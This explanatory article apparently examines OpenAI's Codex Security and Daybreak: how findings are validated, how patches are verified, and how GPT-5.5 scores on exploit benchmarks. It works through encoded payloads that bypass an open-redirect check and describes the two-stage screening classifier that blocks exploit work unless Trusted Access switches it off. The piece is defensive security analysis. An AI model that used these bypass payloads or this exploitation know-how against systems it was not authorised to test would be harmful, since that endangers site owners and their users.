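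A finding can keep a high or critical severity rating only if a professional reviewer could accept the attack without a long speculative argument. OpenAI's examples of critical flaws include account takeover and running code on someone else's machine, with proof that an attacker's input can cause it. Flaws that require the attacker to already have administrator access should usually rank lower.

Open redirects are also listed among the issues that usually shouldn't stay high or critical unless they are part of a serious exploit chain, so the login redirect would probably get a low rating. Anthropic's model gave that rating to a similar flaw in Supabase, a platform for building applications. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-EFRBDRNP · supabase/supabase* describes how the code sent users to any address in a `returnTo` value after they created an organisation. The rating should be higher if the server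 also attached a login token to the address, because the attacker's site could then use the token to take over the account.

The repository often doesn't show how a company has deployed its software. A later copy of the instructions, skills.sh's *Security Attack Path Analysis* (2026), says that this missing information can lower confidence in a finding but isn't enough by itself to reject one that has other support.

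### When reproduction fails

A finding can stay unvalidated for at least three reasons: the flaw isn't real, the test was wrong, or the environment lacked something the attack needs. An engineer can use the logs to correct the test, supply a missing service or investigate by hand. In the plugin, the model also has to record the proof gap, meaning exactly what it couldn't establish.

Flaws that depend on how software is deployed are especially hard to reproduce. Suppose an internal service trusts any request that carries a certain header, because a gateway is supposed to remove that header from outside traffic. Whether an outsider can exploit this depends on the gateway's settings, which may be in another repository or in a cloud account. A test in a container with only the service's code can show that the service trusts the header, but not that the gateway would let the header through. OpenAI's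 instructions say that missing services, passwords or cloud accounts aren't grounds for suppressing a finding.

When a suspected vulnerability depends on a business rule, reproducing the behavior doesn't prove that it is a flaw. For example, a shop's software might let an employee approve a refund that the same employee requested. A test can reproduce this every time, but only the shop knows whether its rules allow it. A written policy would therefore help more than a better test.

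Automatic tests can't always confirm even well-documented flaws. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) assembled 265 known vulnerabilities from projects such as Firefox and OpenSSL. Automatic checks confirmed 217, mostly by replaying a proof of concept on versions with and without the flaw. People had to assess the other 48, which included races (flaws that appear only when events happen in a particular order) and code for old platforms that the researchers couldn't fully run.

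OpenAI's work on the Linux kernel shows a larger gap between flagged and demonstrated issues when the findings are new. OpenAI says GPT-5.5-Cyber flagged hundreds of issues, and the system automatically produced proofs of concept for 32 of them. The rest could be false, or real but hard to trigger, and the published count doesn't separate the two.

### What validation does to the numbers

An invented example shows why validation helps and what errors it can make. Suppose a search produces 1,000 candidates, of which 100 are real. Validation reproduces 80 of the real flaws and wrongly passes 18 of the 900 false candidates.

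| | Real | Not real | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validated | 80 | 18 | 98 |
| Unvalidated | 20 | 882 | 902 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Validation raises precision, the share of findings that are real, from 10 percent to about 82 percent (80 of 98). An engineer who reads only the validated findings has 98 to check instead of 1,000.

The engineer also misses 20 real flaws. Validation keeps 80 percent of the real flaws among the candidates, so its recall, the share of real flaws it finds, is 80 percent. Recall for the whole system would be lower if the search had missed other real flaws. The 20 are hard to recover because only about one in 45 of the unvalidated candidates is real.

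Precision also depends on how many real flaws there were to begin with. Let *r* be the share of candidates that are real, *s* the share of real flaws that validation reproduces, and *f* the share of false candidates that it wrongly passes:

precision = *rs* / (*rs* + (1 − *r*)*f*)

In the example, *r* is 0.1, *s* is 0.8 and *f* is 0.02. If only 1 percent of candidates were real and validation worked as well as before, precision would fall to about 29 percent. A product that seems accurate on neglected code can therefore produce many false alarms on code that experts have already reviewed many times.

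### Why a false finding can pass

A test can confirm that software behaves as a finding describes without showing that the behaviour is a vulnerability. Patch Day Alert's *Daybreak shipped without a single number of its own* (2026) recounts how Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer tool curl, reviewed five findings from Anthropic's Claude Mythos. One was a real vulnerability of low severity, one was a bug with no security impact, and three described behaviour that curl's documentation already explained, which running curl would have confirmed even though it wasn't a flaw.

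Trail of Bits had the most success with this problem when projects wrote down what they considered a vulnerability. Its engineers found the security documentation for pyca/cryptography "dramatically effective" at reducing false positives. AGENTS.md files that listed the documents for the model to read gave the most consistent results. The firm's own general false-positive checker, fp-check, helped only to a limited extent.

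Severity needed the same kind of guidance. Trail of Bits reports that, without explicit criteria, models rate everything as critical. This makes the ratings useless for deciding what to fix first. OpenAI's long list of severity rules looks like a response to this tendency, though general rules can't cover what a particular project promises its users. Trail of Bits gives no counts from before and after it added the documents, so its account supports the claim that they helped but doesn't show how much.

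### OpenAI's figures for noise

In March 2026, before GPT-5.5 and Daybreak, OpenAI published three improvements from the beta of Codex Security:

- noise fell by 84 percent in one case, comparing repeated scans of the same repositories since the initial rollout
- the rate of findings with over-reported severity fell by more than 90 percent
- false positive rates fell by more than 50 percent across all repositories

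These are relative changes, and OpenAI didn't publish the rates it started from. A halving could mean that false findings fell from 80 percent of the total to 40 percent, or from 10 percent to 5. At 40 percent, they would still waste much of an engineer's time. OpenAI also didn't define "noise" or say how many real flaws the newer version missed, which matters because a scanner can cut its false positives by reporting fewer findings.

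OpenAI also said that critical issues appeared in under 0.1 percent of 1.2 million scanned commits, and presented this as a sign of low noise. The figure shows that the product rarely reports critical issues, but not how often those reports are correct.

Patch Day Alert criticised OpenAI for launching Daybreak without a precision, recall or false-positive figure. The 92 percent detection rate in some launch coverage came from a test of Aardvark on repositories that OpenAI had chosen. In June, OpenAI wrote that telling actionable issues from noise was one of the things that matter in practice, and that it was still evaluating GPT-5.5-Cyber on complex repositories and real repair work.

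### Independent measurements

Outside tests of Codex, the general coding agent, disagree widely. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, tested Codex with GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Code on known flaws in C and C++ projects. The two agents averaged about 60 percent recall and 32 percent precision. Endor Labs, which sells a competing scanner, measured 86 percent precision for Codex but ranked its recall near the bottom of the tools tested. Different code, instructions and definitions of a correct finding could account for much of the gap, so customers can't predict Codex Security's precision from either figure.

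Li and colleagues also examined 5,896 false positives from a mix of AI and traditional tools on active projects. In 3,734 of them, the tool had misjudged the role of a point in the program, for example by treating harmless data as if an attacker controlled it. Codex assigned most of the causes of the false positives, and the researchers checked samples by hand. A good threat model should help prevent such misjudgments, since it records which inputs an attacker controls.

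Yang and colleagues, mostly at the University of Illinois, tested Codex Security. They gave agents real code changes that had introduced vulnerabilities, along with the repository but no hint about the flaw. An agent earned credit only if it explained the cause correctly. With the same model, Codex Security's recall was 8.3 percentage points lower than plain Codex's, mostly because it more often reported nothing. Anthropic's security harness, the software that directs its model through a review, raised recall by 7.7 points on the tasks it completed, but it cost more and produced more reports.

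The drop fits the trade-off in the invented example, where demanding more evidence removes some real flaws along with the false ones. But the researchers ran Codex Security as a static scan of each change and ruled out long builds and tests, so it had little chance to reproduce suspected flaws. A full scan with a working environment might lose fewer real flaws.

The study also found a type of error that validation may not catch. In 68 percent of the misses across the eight models tested, the agent reported something in a file that contained the flaw but gave the wrong explanation. A test based on that explanation would probably fail, leaving the engineer with an unvalidated finding that was close to a real vulnerability.

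Whether a finding counts as correct also depends on how precisely it must locate the flaw. *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (Tal, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested Codex Security with GPT-5.6 Sol on 108 vulnerabilities in 20 web applications. Codex Security identified the right file for 80, but only 34 counted under the main rule. For most flaws, that rule required locating both the point where the attacker's data enters and the dangerous operation, each within two lines. Codex Security typically pointed to a line above the dangerous call, and the count rose to 71 when the researchers allowed ten lines.

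An engineer reading the code would probably find the flaw from ten lines away, so 71 seems a fairer measure of detection than 34. Snyk's static analyser scored 89 under the strict rule. All the researchers work for Snyk, and they used AI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, to plant some of the flaws. They ran each product only once per application, although results can vary between runs.

Precision is harder to measure in such a test. The AI tools reported at least seven real vulnerabilities of the tested types that were missing from the answer key, and a simple comparison with the key would count these as false positives. Tal and colleagues therefore treat measured precision as a lower bound. Both this study and the one from Illinois score the complete product, including its threat model and search, so they can't isolate the effect of validation. Measuring that effect would require counting how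 many validated and unvalidated findings from the same scans were real.

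## How does it write a patch and check that the patch works?

When Codex Security can propose a fix, it produces a diff, a text file that lists the lines to remove from the code and the lines to add. OpenAI describes a minimal diff with the filename and line context, meaning a few unchanged lines around each edit that show where it belongs. In the open redirect from the earlier sections, the server checks `redirect_url` against a pattern and only then decodes it. A diff that moves the decoding ahead of the check might look like this:

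```diff
--- a/login.js
+++ b/login.js
@@ -18,4 +18,4 @@
   let target = body.redirect_url;
+  target = decodeURIComponent(target);
   if (!SAFE_PATH.test(target)) return reject();
-  target = decodeURIComponent(target);
   redirectTo(target);
```

The plus sign marks the added line, and the minus sign marks the removed line. Users of the cloud version can turn the diff into a pull request from the findings page.

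An engineer can read a two-line diff quickly, but it can still be wrong. This one closes the vulnerability but also stops some users from reaching pages that used to work, so it doesn't quite meet OpenAI's goal that a fix should match the intent behind the system.

### How the plugin writes a fix

OpenAI's *Fix and verify security findings* lists five stages for a repair in the plugin: generating the patch, reviewing it, applying it, verifying it and closing the finding. Codex writes the patch without changing the user's working copy. When the user applies it, Codex first confirms that the code is still the version it wrote the patch for and that the diff hasn't changed. During verification, Codex runs checks but edits nothing. Even if all the checks pass, the finding stays open until someone closes it and records why.

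OpenAI's *fix-finding*, the skill file for writing patches, ranks what a repair must get right. Codex must first establish whether the code is vulnerable. It must then close the hole completely, next preserve legitimate behaviour, and only later follow the project's conventions and limit the size of the change. "Minimal" therefore means the smallest change that meets all the other requirements, even if a shorter one would stop the attack.

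Before editing the code, Codex traces the route from the attacker's input to the harm and, where possible, starts a second agent to trace it independently. Codex also reproduces the flaw if it can, and sends one legitimate input along the same route to see how the program should behave. It then puts the fix at the narrowest point that all affected requests pass through. For example, if several pages use the same redirect function, the check belongs in that function rather than only in the login page.

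OpenAI then requires Codex to check whether another route or encoding still reaches the flaw, and whether the patch makes the code reject ordinary input it used to accept. After the tests, a fresh agent looks for the same problems. It gets the finding, the repository and the diff, but not the reasoning behind the patch or any claim that tests passed, so it has to reach its own conclusion. Codex must confirm any problem this reviewer reports before acting on it, and OpenAI allows only one round of review.

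A repair attempt ends as `fixed`, `no_change` or `blocked`. Codex returns `no_change` if the code is already safe, and `blocked` if it lacks evidence, a tool or a decision that only the product's owners can make. The shop software that lets employees approve their own refunds would probably get `blocked`.

In standard mode, Codex must run the relevant checks before it labels a flaw `fixed`. OpenAI also offers a static mode, in which Codex only reads the code and the diff. In that mode, Codex can still label a flaw `fixed`, as long as it states that it ran nothing.

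### Working through a backlog

Before the plugin repairs anything, it can sort a company's alerts from other tools. According to OpenAI's *Triage a backlog*, Codex does this without running the program and marks each alert `confirmed`, `not_actionable` or `needs_review`.

Codex also ranks the confirmed alerts from P0 downwards by how easily an attacker could exploit them. The ranking is relative to the batch, so even a batch of trivial flaws has a P0. Codex keeps a separate result for each alert, even duplicates, so two alerts about the same flaw could lead to two repair tasks. The second should end as `no_change` once the first fix is in place.

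A person must accept a confirmed finding before Codex starts to repair it. OpenAI's *Remediate a vulnerability backlog* recommends giving Codex one finding at a time, along with the affected files, any existing proof and the rule that the fix must enforce. For the redirect, the rule might be that the browser always stays on the site after login. Scanner alerts often don't include such a rule, so someone may have to write it. OpenAI tells Codex to ask before guessing at a product policy.

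In June, OpenAI promoted the plugin as a way to automate patch generation "at scale". In practice this means running many repairs, each in its own task. The command-line tool has a `patch` command that, according to OpenAI, uses the same skill file. A company can also set up an automated job that scans each new change and attempts a fix for everything it finds. Nobody accepts the findings individually in that case, but OpenAI still expects the patches to go through the company's normal code review.

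### Four meanings of "verified"

At its weakest, "verified" means only that the original proof of concept no longer works. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) used a careful version of this test on 23 AI-written patches. The attack had to succeed on the original code, fail with the patch and succeed again once the patch was removed. All 23 patches passed, and the sequence makes it unlikely that something other than the patch stopped the attack. But a patch that blocks only that one input would also pass, as would one that breaks the program, so the paper doesn't present the result as a measure of correctness.

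A stronger claim is that the patch also stops variants of the attack. *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet et al., 2026) describes a case from plexus-utils, a Java library that unpacks archives. An archive could contain a file named `../escape.txt`, which the library would write outside the folder the user had chosen. In 2016 the project added a check that the file's full path starts with the folder's path. If the folder is `/tmp/x/target`, the check blocks `/tmp/x/escape.txt` but allows `/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f`, which is in a different folder whose name starts with `target`. The project fixed this more than nine years later by including the slash after the folder's name in the comparison.

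The people who wrote the 2016 fix understood the flaw and knew where it was. *VulnRepairEval* (2025) lists similar cases in the Python projects PyYAML, Pillow and Django, where an incomplete fix led to a new CVE.

"Verified" can also mean that the software still does what it did before. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, give the example of the programming language PHP, whose `range()` function crashed when a program passed it the number 9.9 and an empty list. One possible patch reports an error whenever either value isn't text. It stops the crash and passes PHP's existing tests, but it also rejects 9.9 together with the text "0", a combination that PHP deliberately accepts. PHP's developers kept that behaviour in their fix and added a test for it.

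Finally, the fix has to be running on the machines that need it. A fix to zlib protects a product only after zlib's maintainers publish it and the product's makers ship a version that includes it. A merged pull request doesn't mean that either has happened.

OpenAI's documents cover the first three claims in the table and leave the last to the customer.

| Claim | What OpenAI asks Codex to do | What the customer has to do |
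|---|---|---|
| The original attack fails | Rerun the proof of concept or the strongest available substitute | Provide an environment where the attack can run |
| Variants fail | Check nearby bypasses and another class of malicious input | Decide whether a sensitive flaw needs a wider search |
| Existing behaviour survives | Test legitimate inputs and run the relevant project tests | Look for behaviour that the tests don't cover |
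| The fix is deployed | Nothing in the repair step | Merge, release and install it, then check the live system |

By autumn, OpenAI's diagram of the Daybreak loop included deployment, with the wording "Patch, deploy, verify". In the accompanying text, people still independently verify the deployed fixes.

When Codex Security adds a regression test, the project can rerun it after every later change, which helps stop the flaw from returning. But the test covers only the inputs that Codex chose. OpenAI also recommends running Codex Code Review on the patches, in addition to the team's normal review, to catch changes that break something. If both products use similar models, though, they may miss the same mistakes.

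The command-line tool can compare two scans and mark a finding as resolved if the later scan doesn't contain it. According to OpenAI, the tool doesn't do this when the later scan was incomplete or left out the relevant code. The comparison is still weaker evidence of a fix than rerunning the proof of concept, because two complete scans can differ by chance and the later one may have missed the vulnerability.

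### Three patches for the redirect

The proof of concept for the redirect submits `/%2Fexample.com`. One obvious patch, rejecting any value that contains `%2F`, makes the original test pass, but an attacker can still reach the other site by sending `/%2fexample.com` because URL encoding's codes aren't case-sensitive.

A check that ignores case would block that variant too, but not `/%5Cexample.com`. `%5C` stands for a backslash, which browsers treat as a slash in web addresses. If the server sends the decoded value on unchanged, the browser again leaves the site. The solver query from the section on finding flaws would have missed this variant because it covered only decoded values that begin with two slashes.

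The diff at the start of this section decodes the value before checking it against the old pattern. The check now runs on the value that the browser will receive, so it rejects all three attacks. But it also rejects `/my%20page`, a legitimate address that decodes to `/my page`, because the pattern doesn't allow spaces. Before the patch, the code checked the address without decoding it, and the pattern allows `%20`.

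The better patch decodes first and adds a space to the permitted characters, which changes the pattern to `^/(?!/)[\w%./ -]*$`.

| Value submitted | Original code | Reject `%2F` | Decode first, keep pattern | Decode first, allow spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `/account` | Works | Works | Works | Works |
| `/%2Fexample.com` | Leaves the site | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| `/%2fexample.com` | Leaves the site | Leaves the site | Blocked | Blocked |
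| `/%5Cexample.com` | Leaves the site | Leaves the site | Blocked | Blocked |
| `/my%20page` | Works | Works | Wrongly rejected | Works |

A test suite with only the first two rows would accept all three patches. A variant of the attack exposes the flaw in the patch that rejects `%2F`, and an ordinary page with a space in its name exposes the flaw in the patch that keeps the old pattern.

Programmers often write `\s` for a space in a pattern, but doing so in the better patch would reopen the vulnerability because `\s` also matches a tab. The value `/%09/example.com` decodes to a slash, a tab and `/example.com`. Browsers remove tabs from web addresses, which leaves `//example.com`. The new pattern also rejects `/q%26a`, which worked before if the site has a page called `/q&a`. Only someone who knows which addresses the site uses can tell whether the fix is complete.

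OpenAI addresses both kinds of mistake by instructing Codex to check equivalent encodings and look for ordinary inputs that the patch newly rejects. Experiments are needed to measure how reliably a model does this.

### How often AI patches are correct

The most relevant studies test general coding agents, including Codex, rather than Codex Security's own repair step. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 agents on repairing 213 flaws in C and C++ programs. Each agent received the code, an input that crashed the program, the crash report and the commands to build and run the program. This is roughly what Codex Security would have after validating a memory error in a working environment.

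The researchers chose flaws whose cause lay outside the functions listed in the crash report. They moved old flaws into newer versions of the same projects and rewrote the surrounding code, so that a model couldn't just repeat a published fix from its training data. To count as a solution, a patch had to stop the original crash and related crashes that the researchers had found by fuzzing. The patched program also had to pass the project's working tests and give the same results on harmless inputs as a version with a fix that the researchers had checked by hand.

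| Agent and model | Original crash stopped | Every check passed |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis, both of these models | 92.0% | 48.4% |
| Buttercup, GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.3% | 42.7% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 42.3% |
| RoboDuck, GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.5% | 29.6% |

About four in ten of the Codex patches that stopped the original crash failed another check. Codex failed the behaviour checks on 29 percent of tasks and the tests for related crashes on 18 percent, and it failed both on some tasks. There were 67 tasks that no agent solved, and raising the spending limit to five times the original barely helped.

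Many weak patches changed the code where the program crashed instead of the code that caused the crash. Shen and colleagues show this with a flaw in mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. When a function call has 15 or more arguments, mruby's compiler should pack them into a list. Because of a wrong number in the compiler, it sometimes didn't, and the part of mruby that runs the program then treated an ordinary value as a list and crashed. The developers corrected the number. An AI agent instead added a check where the crash occurred, which stopped that crash but left similar calls vulnerable. If the first argument was itself a list, the call passed the new check and the program silently used the wrong data.

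The mruby flaw comes from SEC-bench, an older set of 300 public flaws. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol stopped 97.3 percent of the original crashes in that set. For 92 of the flaws, the developers' fix was outside the functions listed in the crash report. In 64 percent of these cases, Codex changed a function in the report and still passed the test.

Codex may also have remembered some of the answers. On SEC-bench, 22 percent of its patches closely matched the developers' own, compared with 8.3 percent when GPT-5.6 Sol saw only the vulnerable code and couldn't explore the repository. An agent that worked out an obvious fix itself would also match, so the figure doesn't prove copying, but it is a good reason to trust the newer benchmark more, because Codex Security can't remember a published fix for a flaw it has just discovered.

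The published results don't include GPT-5.5. With the same agent software, GPT-5 solved 42.3 percent of the tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 58.2 percent. GPT-5.5 came out between those two models, so a score between theirs is a reasonable guess. GPT-5.6 Sol's score is a better guide to the current product, because that model was the command-line tool's default by August.

Codex Security might do better than 59 percent. Its instructions call for the checks that many of these patches failed, and OpenAI sets the command-line tool to extra-high reasoning effort by default, while the researchers used medium. The study's tasks were also deliberately harder than average. But nobody has published measurements of how much these differences help, and the study doesn't cover web flaws such as the redirect.

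#### The AI Cyber Challenge

Atlantis, Buttercup and RoboDuck were the top three systems in the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition for systems that find and patch flaws without human help. DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final in August 2025. Security experts wrote 63 flaws by hand for the final, 40 in C and 23 in Java, so that models couldn't recall existing fixes.

When run with newer models, all three systems, including Trail of Bits' Buttercup, solved fewer of Shen and colleagues' tasks than Codex did, although Atlantis could spend four times as much per task. The results suggest that a strong general agent no longer needs specialised repair software to compete. They don't show that such software is useless, because the teams designed these systems for the competition and for earlier models.

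The challenge also provides some evidence on how often patches that pass automatic checks are wrong. Shen and colleagues cite an earlier study of patches from Claude Code and from Team Atlanta, which built Atlantis. The patches could pass every automatic check, yet 16 to 38 percent didn't do what a proper fix should. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) describes expert review as usually reliable for judging whether a patch is correct, but too laborious for modern backlogs. This is a serious problem for Daybreak's promise to relieve the patching bottleneck, because experts would still have to look for the errors that the tests miss.

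#### Tests that the developers wrote

Le and colleagues collected 112 bugs from 84 projects in C, C++, Go and Rust, and checked patches with the tests that developers had added when they fixed each bug. Claude Opus 4.7's patches stopped the original attack in 90.2 percent of cases but passed the developers' tests in only 60.7 percent. Among the patches that stopped the attack, 32.7 percent failed those tests.

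The projects' older tests would have caught few of these problems, since 94.6 percent of the patches passed them. A company that relies on its existing tests to check AI patches may therefore be falsely reassured. But developers' tests can be too strict. A patch that is just as safe might fail because it words an error message differently, so some of the 32.7 percent may be acceptable fixes.

Le and colleagues also tested whether patches improve when the agent is given a proof of concept, as Codex Security can do after validation. For the 62 Go bugs, the share of patches that stopped the attack rose from 69.4 to 95.2 percent, but the share that passed the developers' tests rose only from 41.9 to 48.4 percent. For the 25 C and C++ bugs, where the proof of concept was usually an unreadable file, neither figure changed. The study used Claude Sonnet 4.0, a much older model than GPT-5.5, but the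 pattern makes sense because a proof of concept shows exactly what a patch must block and much less about what it must preserve.

An earlier study, *Why LLMs Fail* (2026), found a much lower success rate. It analysed 319 AI patches for 64 Java flaws, and over half used a fundamentally wrong approach. Fix rates ranged from zero for input validation flaws to 45 percent for infinite loops. These rates are a poor guide to GPT-5.5, because the agents in the later studies did far better at stopping attacks. But the redirect is an input validation flaw, and its three patches suggest why such flaws are hard to fix. The code has to separate good values from bad ones in every form an attacker might send.

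#### Attacking the patch again

Iranmanesh and colleagues had one AI agent write a patch and another try to get around it. Their system, P2Patch, starts with a working exploit. Once the patch blocks that exploit, the attacking agent looks for a different exploit of the same flaw. The system runs the new exploit, and if it works, the patching agent has to block it too. This cycle can repeat up to a fixed limit. The finished patch must block every exploit found.

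The researchers tried this on 101 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java projects. In 41 percent of runs, the attacking agent found another working exploit after the patch had blocked the original one. The true share of incomplete patches could be higher, since a failed search doesn't prove that no exploit exists.

The researchers tested the finished patches with exploits that neither agent had seen. P2Patch blocked 84.7 percent of the exploits that the official fix blocks, while Claude Code, working from the same report in a single pass, blocked 78.1 percent. P2Patch also blocked 62.5 percent of the exploits that still worked after the official fix, and Claude Code blocked 42.1 percent, so an AI patch can sometimes protect against attacks that the project's own developers missed.

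Codex Security's repair step falls between the two methods. A separate reviewer agent looks for ways around the patch, but only by reading the code, and OpenAI stops after one round. Codex can then test what the reviewer suggests. The results from P2Patch suggest that for an important flaw, a team should start a new search against the patched code and keep going until the attacks stop working.

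## What does GPT-5.5 add, and what do its test scores measure?

Codex Security supplies the instructions, the tools and the sandbox. GPT-5.5 has to decide which code to read, what to test and when to give up on an idea, often over hundreds of steps. It also must not refuse security work that could equally help an attacker.

*SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could trigger known flaws in two browser engines and the Linux kernel, which each have millions of lines of code. GPT-5.5, running in Codex, averaged between 173 and 297 tool calls per task, depending on the software, and solved 201 of the 344 tasks. GPT-5.4 solved 134 with the same agent and time limit.

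GPT-5.5 improved even more at turning flaws into working attacks. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 898 such tasks. GPT-5.4 solved 54 and GPT-5.5 solved 120.

OpenAI's April system card for GPT-5.5, a report on the model's risks and safeguards, describes VulnLMP, an internal test that is closer to real vulnerability research. The model gets the source code of widely used, well-defended software, including browsers, and can pursue many leads over several days. GPT-5.5 triggered real crashes and worked out their causes. In the strongest runs, it gained some control over what a program read, changed or ran next.

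The model never produced a complete attack. OpenAI found that it searched widely enough but had trouble judging which crashes deserved more work and which were harmless. The same weakness could waste a Daybreak customer's time, but in one case Trail of Bits did see GPT-5.5-Cyber set aside a real but harmless crash in zlib.

### Capability and permission

ExploitGym also shows how much a model's results depend on its developer's restrictions. The researchers ran their main tests through Trusted Access for Cyber, with OpenAI's screening system switched off. When they switched the default screening back on, GPT-5.5 went from 120 successful exploits to none. In 88.2 percent of the attempts, the screening stopped the model before it used any tools. In the rest, the model explored the target but made no progress towards an attack.

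The screening has two stages. A fast classifier picks out text about cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model then checks whether the response belongs to a category OpenAI blocks. For users without Trusted Access, those categories include large-scale automated vulnerability research and chaining exploits. Even with the screening off, GPT-5.4 declined 36 ExploitGym tasks because of its training.

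In the React example from the first section, the same model refused to build an attack at the default access level but built it with Trusted Access. The May preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly reduced refusals further.

OpenAI supports its claim that the June version is also more capable with scores on three benchmarks.

### The three benchmarks

These are the scores that OpenAI published in June.

| Benchmark | What the agent starts with | What it must produce | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5-Cyber |
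|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Code and a description of a known flaw | An input that triggers the flaw | 81.8% | 85.6% |
| ExploitGym | Code, a description and an input that triggers the flaw | An attack that runs unauthorised code | 25.95% | 39.5% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Code, the type of flaw and where to search | An input that triggers the flaw | 63.1% | 69.8% |

#### CyberGym

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,507 flaws from 188 open-source projects. Google's fuzzing service found all of them, and the projects had since fixed them. The agent gets the unfixed code and a short description of the flaw, which usually includes its cause and approximate location. It writes an input, runs the program on it, sees the result and can try again. An input counts only if it crashes the old version, which the researchers built with memory checks, and doesn't crash the fixed one.

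The benchmark therefore mostly tests what Codex Security does during validation, since the description already supplies much of what a search would have to find. Reproducing a flaw still takes skill, and the paper cites an estimate that human experts need about five hours to do it from a public report. In 2025 the best models solved about 20 percent of the tasks, so 81.8 percent is a large improvement in about a year.

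GPT-5.5-Cyber's 3.8-point gain equals about a fifth of the tasks GPT-5.5 failed. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scored 83.8 percent, between the two, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. Scores this high leave little room for CyberGym to distinguish the best models.

Under the scoring rule, an agent gets no credit for an input that also crashes the fixed version, even though the crash may reveal that the fix was incomplete. The researchers examined such inputs and found 17 inadequate patches.

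#### ExploitGym

For each of its 898 flaws, ExploitGym gives the agent an input that triggers the flaw. The agent has to turn that input into an exploit that runs code the attacker shouldn't be able to run. Of the flaws, 520 are in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (Chrome's JavaScript engine) and 193 in the Linux kernel. The researchers place a secret value, called a flag, where only unauthorised code can reach it. The agent must submit the flag, and AI judges then check that the agent used the assigned flaw.

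GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but it captured 90 of them by exploiting a different flaw from the one in the task. The benchmark doesn't count those 90 as successes, although a defender would want to know about the other flaws too.

The 120 successes also came with standard defences switched off. One defence places a program's memory at random addresses, so an attacker can't predict where anything is. When the researchers switched the defences on and repeated the 120 tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 21.

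OpenAI's 25.95 percent corresponds to 233 tasks, almost twice the paper's 120. OpenAI didn't explain the difference, but time is a likely cause. The paper allowed two hours per task, and GPT-5.5 ran out of time on 36 percent of them. OpenAI's September announcement of a later model, *GPT-6 Astra*, mentions a six-hour limit for the benchmark. Different defence settings or scoring could also have raised the result.

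GPT-5.5-Cyber's score of 39.5 percent means it completed 355 tasks, 122 more than GPT-5.5. Some of that gain could come from refusing less often, because a refusal counts as a failure. But if GPT-5.5 refused about as often as GPT-5.4 did in the paper, refusals would explain less than a third of the gap, so GPT-5.5-Cyber also seems to be better at building exploits.

Codex Security rarely needs more than a proof of concept, though a full exploit can help settle how severe a flaw is.

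#### SEC-bench Pro

SEC-bench Pro comes closest to a real search for flaws. It gives the agent the source files to examine, the type of flaw to look for and the kind of error the flaw should cause, but not the flaw's cause, its exact location or an input that triggers it. The agent has 90 minutes and may not use fuzzing, so it has to work from the code. Codex Security starts with less information, because nobody tells it that a particular file contains a flaw.

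The benchmark runs each input on the vulnerable version, the fixed version and the latest version of the software. An AI judge then decides whether the crash came from the right flaw. Lee and colleagues found that a simple rule like CyberGym's would have rejected 56 of GPT-5.5's 106 correct Linux results. In some of these cases, the fixed version still crashed because of a related bug. Across all models, the judge missed 13 of 464 correct results and accepted four wrong ones, and the researchers corrected these errors by hand.

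GPT-5.5 solved 77 percent of the Linux tasks but fewer than half of those in V8 and in SpiderMonkey, Firefox's JavaScript engine. An attacker reaches a kernel flaw through a structured set of system calls, so the task is to find the right calls and the order to make them in. A browser flaw may appear only after the engine has compiled and optimised a script in a particular way, which is harder to arrange.

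GPT-5.5 was also selective about what it submitted. On the 103 V8 tasks, it submitted 100 inputs and solved 49 tasks, while Claude Opus 4.6, running in Anthropic's own agent, submitted 927 and solved 23. Testing ideas privately before reporting them would suit a product whose customers complain about noise.

The paper reports an overall score of 58.4 percent for GPT-5.5, compared with OpenAI's 63.1 percent. An earlier round of the researchers' tests may explain the difference. In that round, Codex had internet access, and in some tasks it downloaded the fix or the original input that triggered the flaw. The kernel tests also ran with administrator rights, so some attacks worked that would have failed for an ordinary user. GPT-5.5 solved 122 Linux tasks in that round and 106 in the final tests, after the researchers cut off internet access and gave the attacks only the rights each flaw required.

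Adding the earlier 122 to the paper's browser results gives 217 of 344, or 63.1 percent, which matches OpenAI's figure. The match could be a coincidence, since OpenAI didn't describe its set-up, but 58.4 percent is still the safer estimate for GPT-5.5. If OpenAI tested GPT-5.5-Cyber under the looser conditions, that model's 69.8 percent is probably also too high.

### What the scores leave out

OpenAI describes the three benchmarks as tests of reproducing, exploiting and discovering flaws. None of them requires a patch, so a model could score 100 percent on all three and still write fixes that break the software. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) includes patch writing in its benchmark of 920 flaws from 139 projects, but OpenAI's June announcement gives no score on it. The patch studies in the previous section are a better guide to Daybreak's repairs than these three scores.

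The benchmarks also reveal little about false alarms, because they build every task around a real flaw and include no clean code.

These tests mostly cover memory errors and related low-level bugs, so they don't show how well GPT-5.5 would find the open redirect from the earlier sections. OpenAI's system card also reports results on CVE-Bench, which tests web applications, and GPT-5.5 did slightly better there than earlier models. But OpenAI withheld the source code and made the model probe each application from outside, whereas Codex Security starts by reading the code.

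### The assessments before release

In the system card, OpenAI rates GPT-5.5's cybersecurity capability as High, one level below Critical on the company's own scale. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI cited GPT-5.5's failure to complete an attack in VulnLMP as part of its case for the lower rating.

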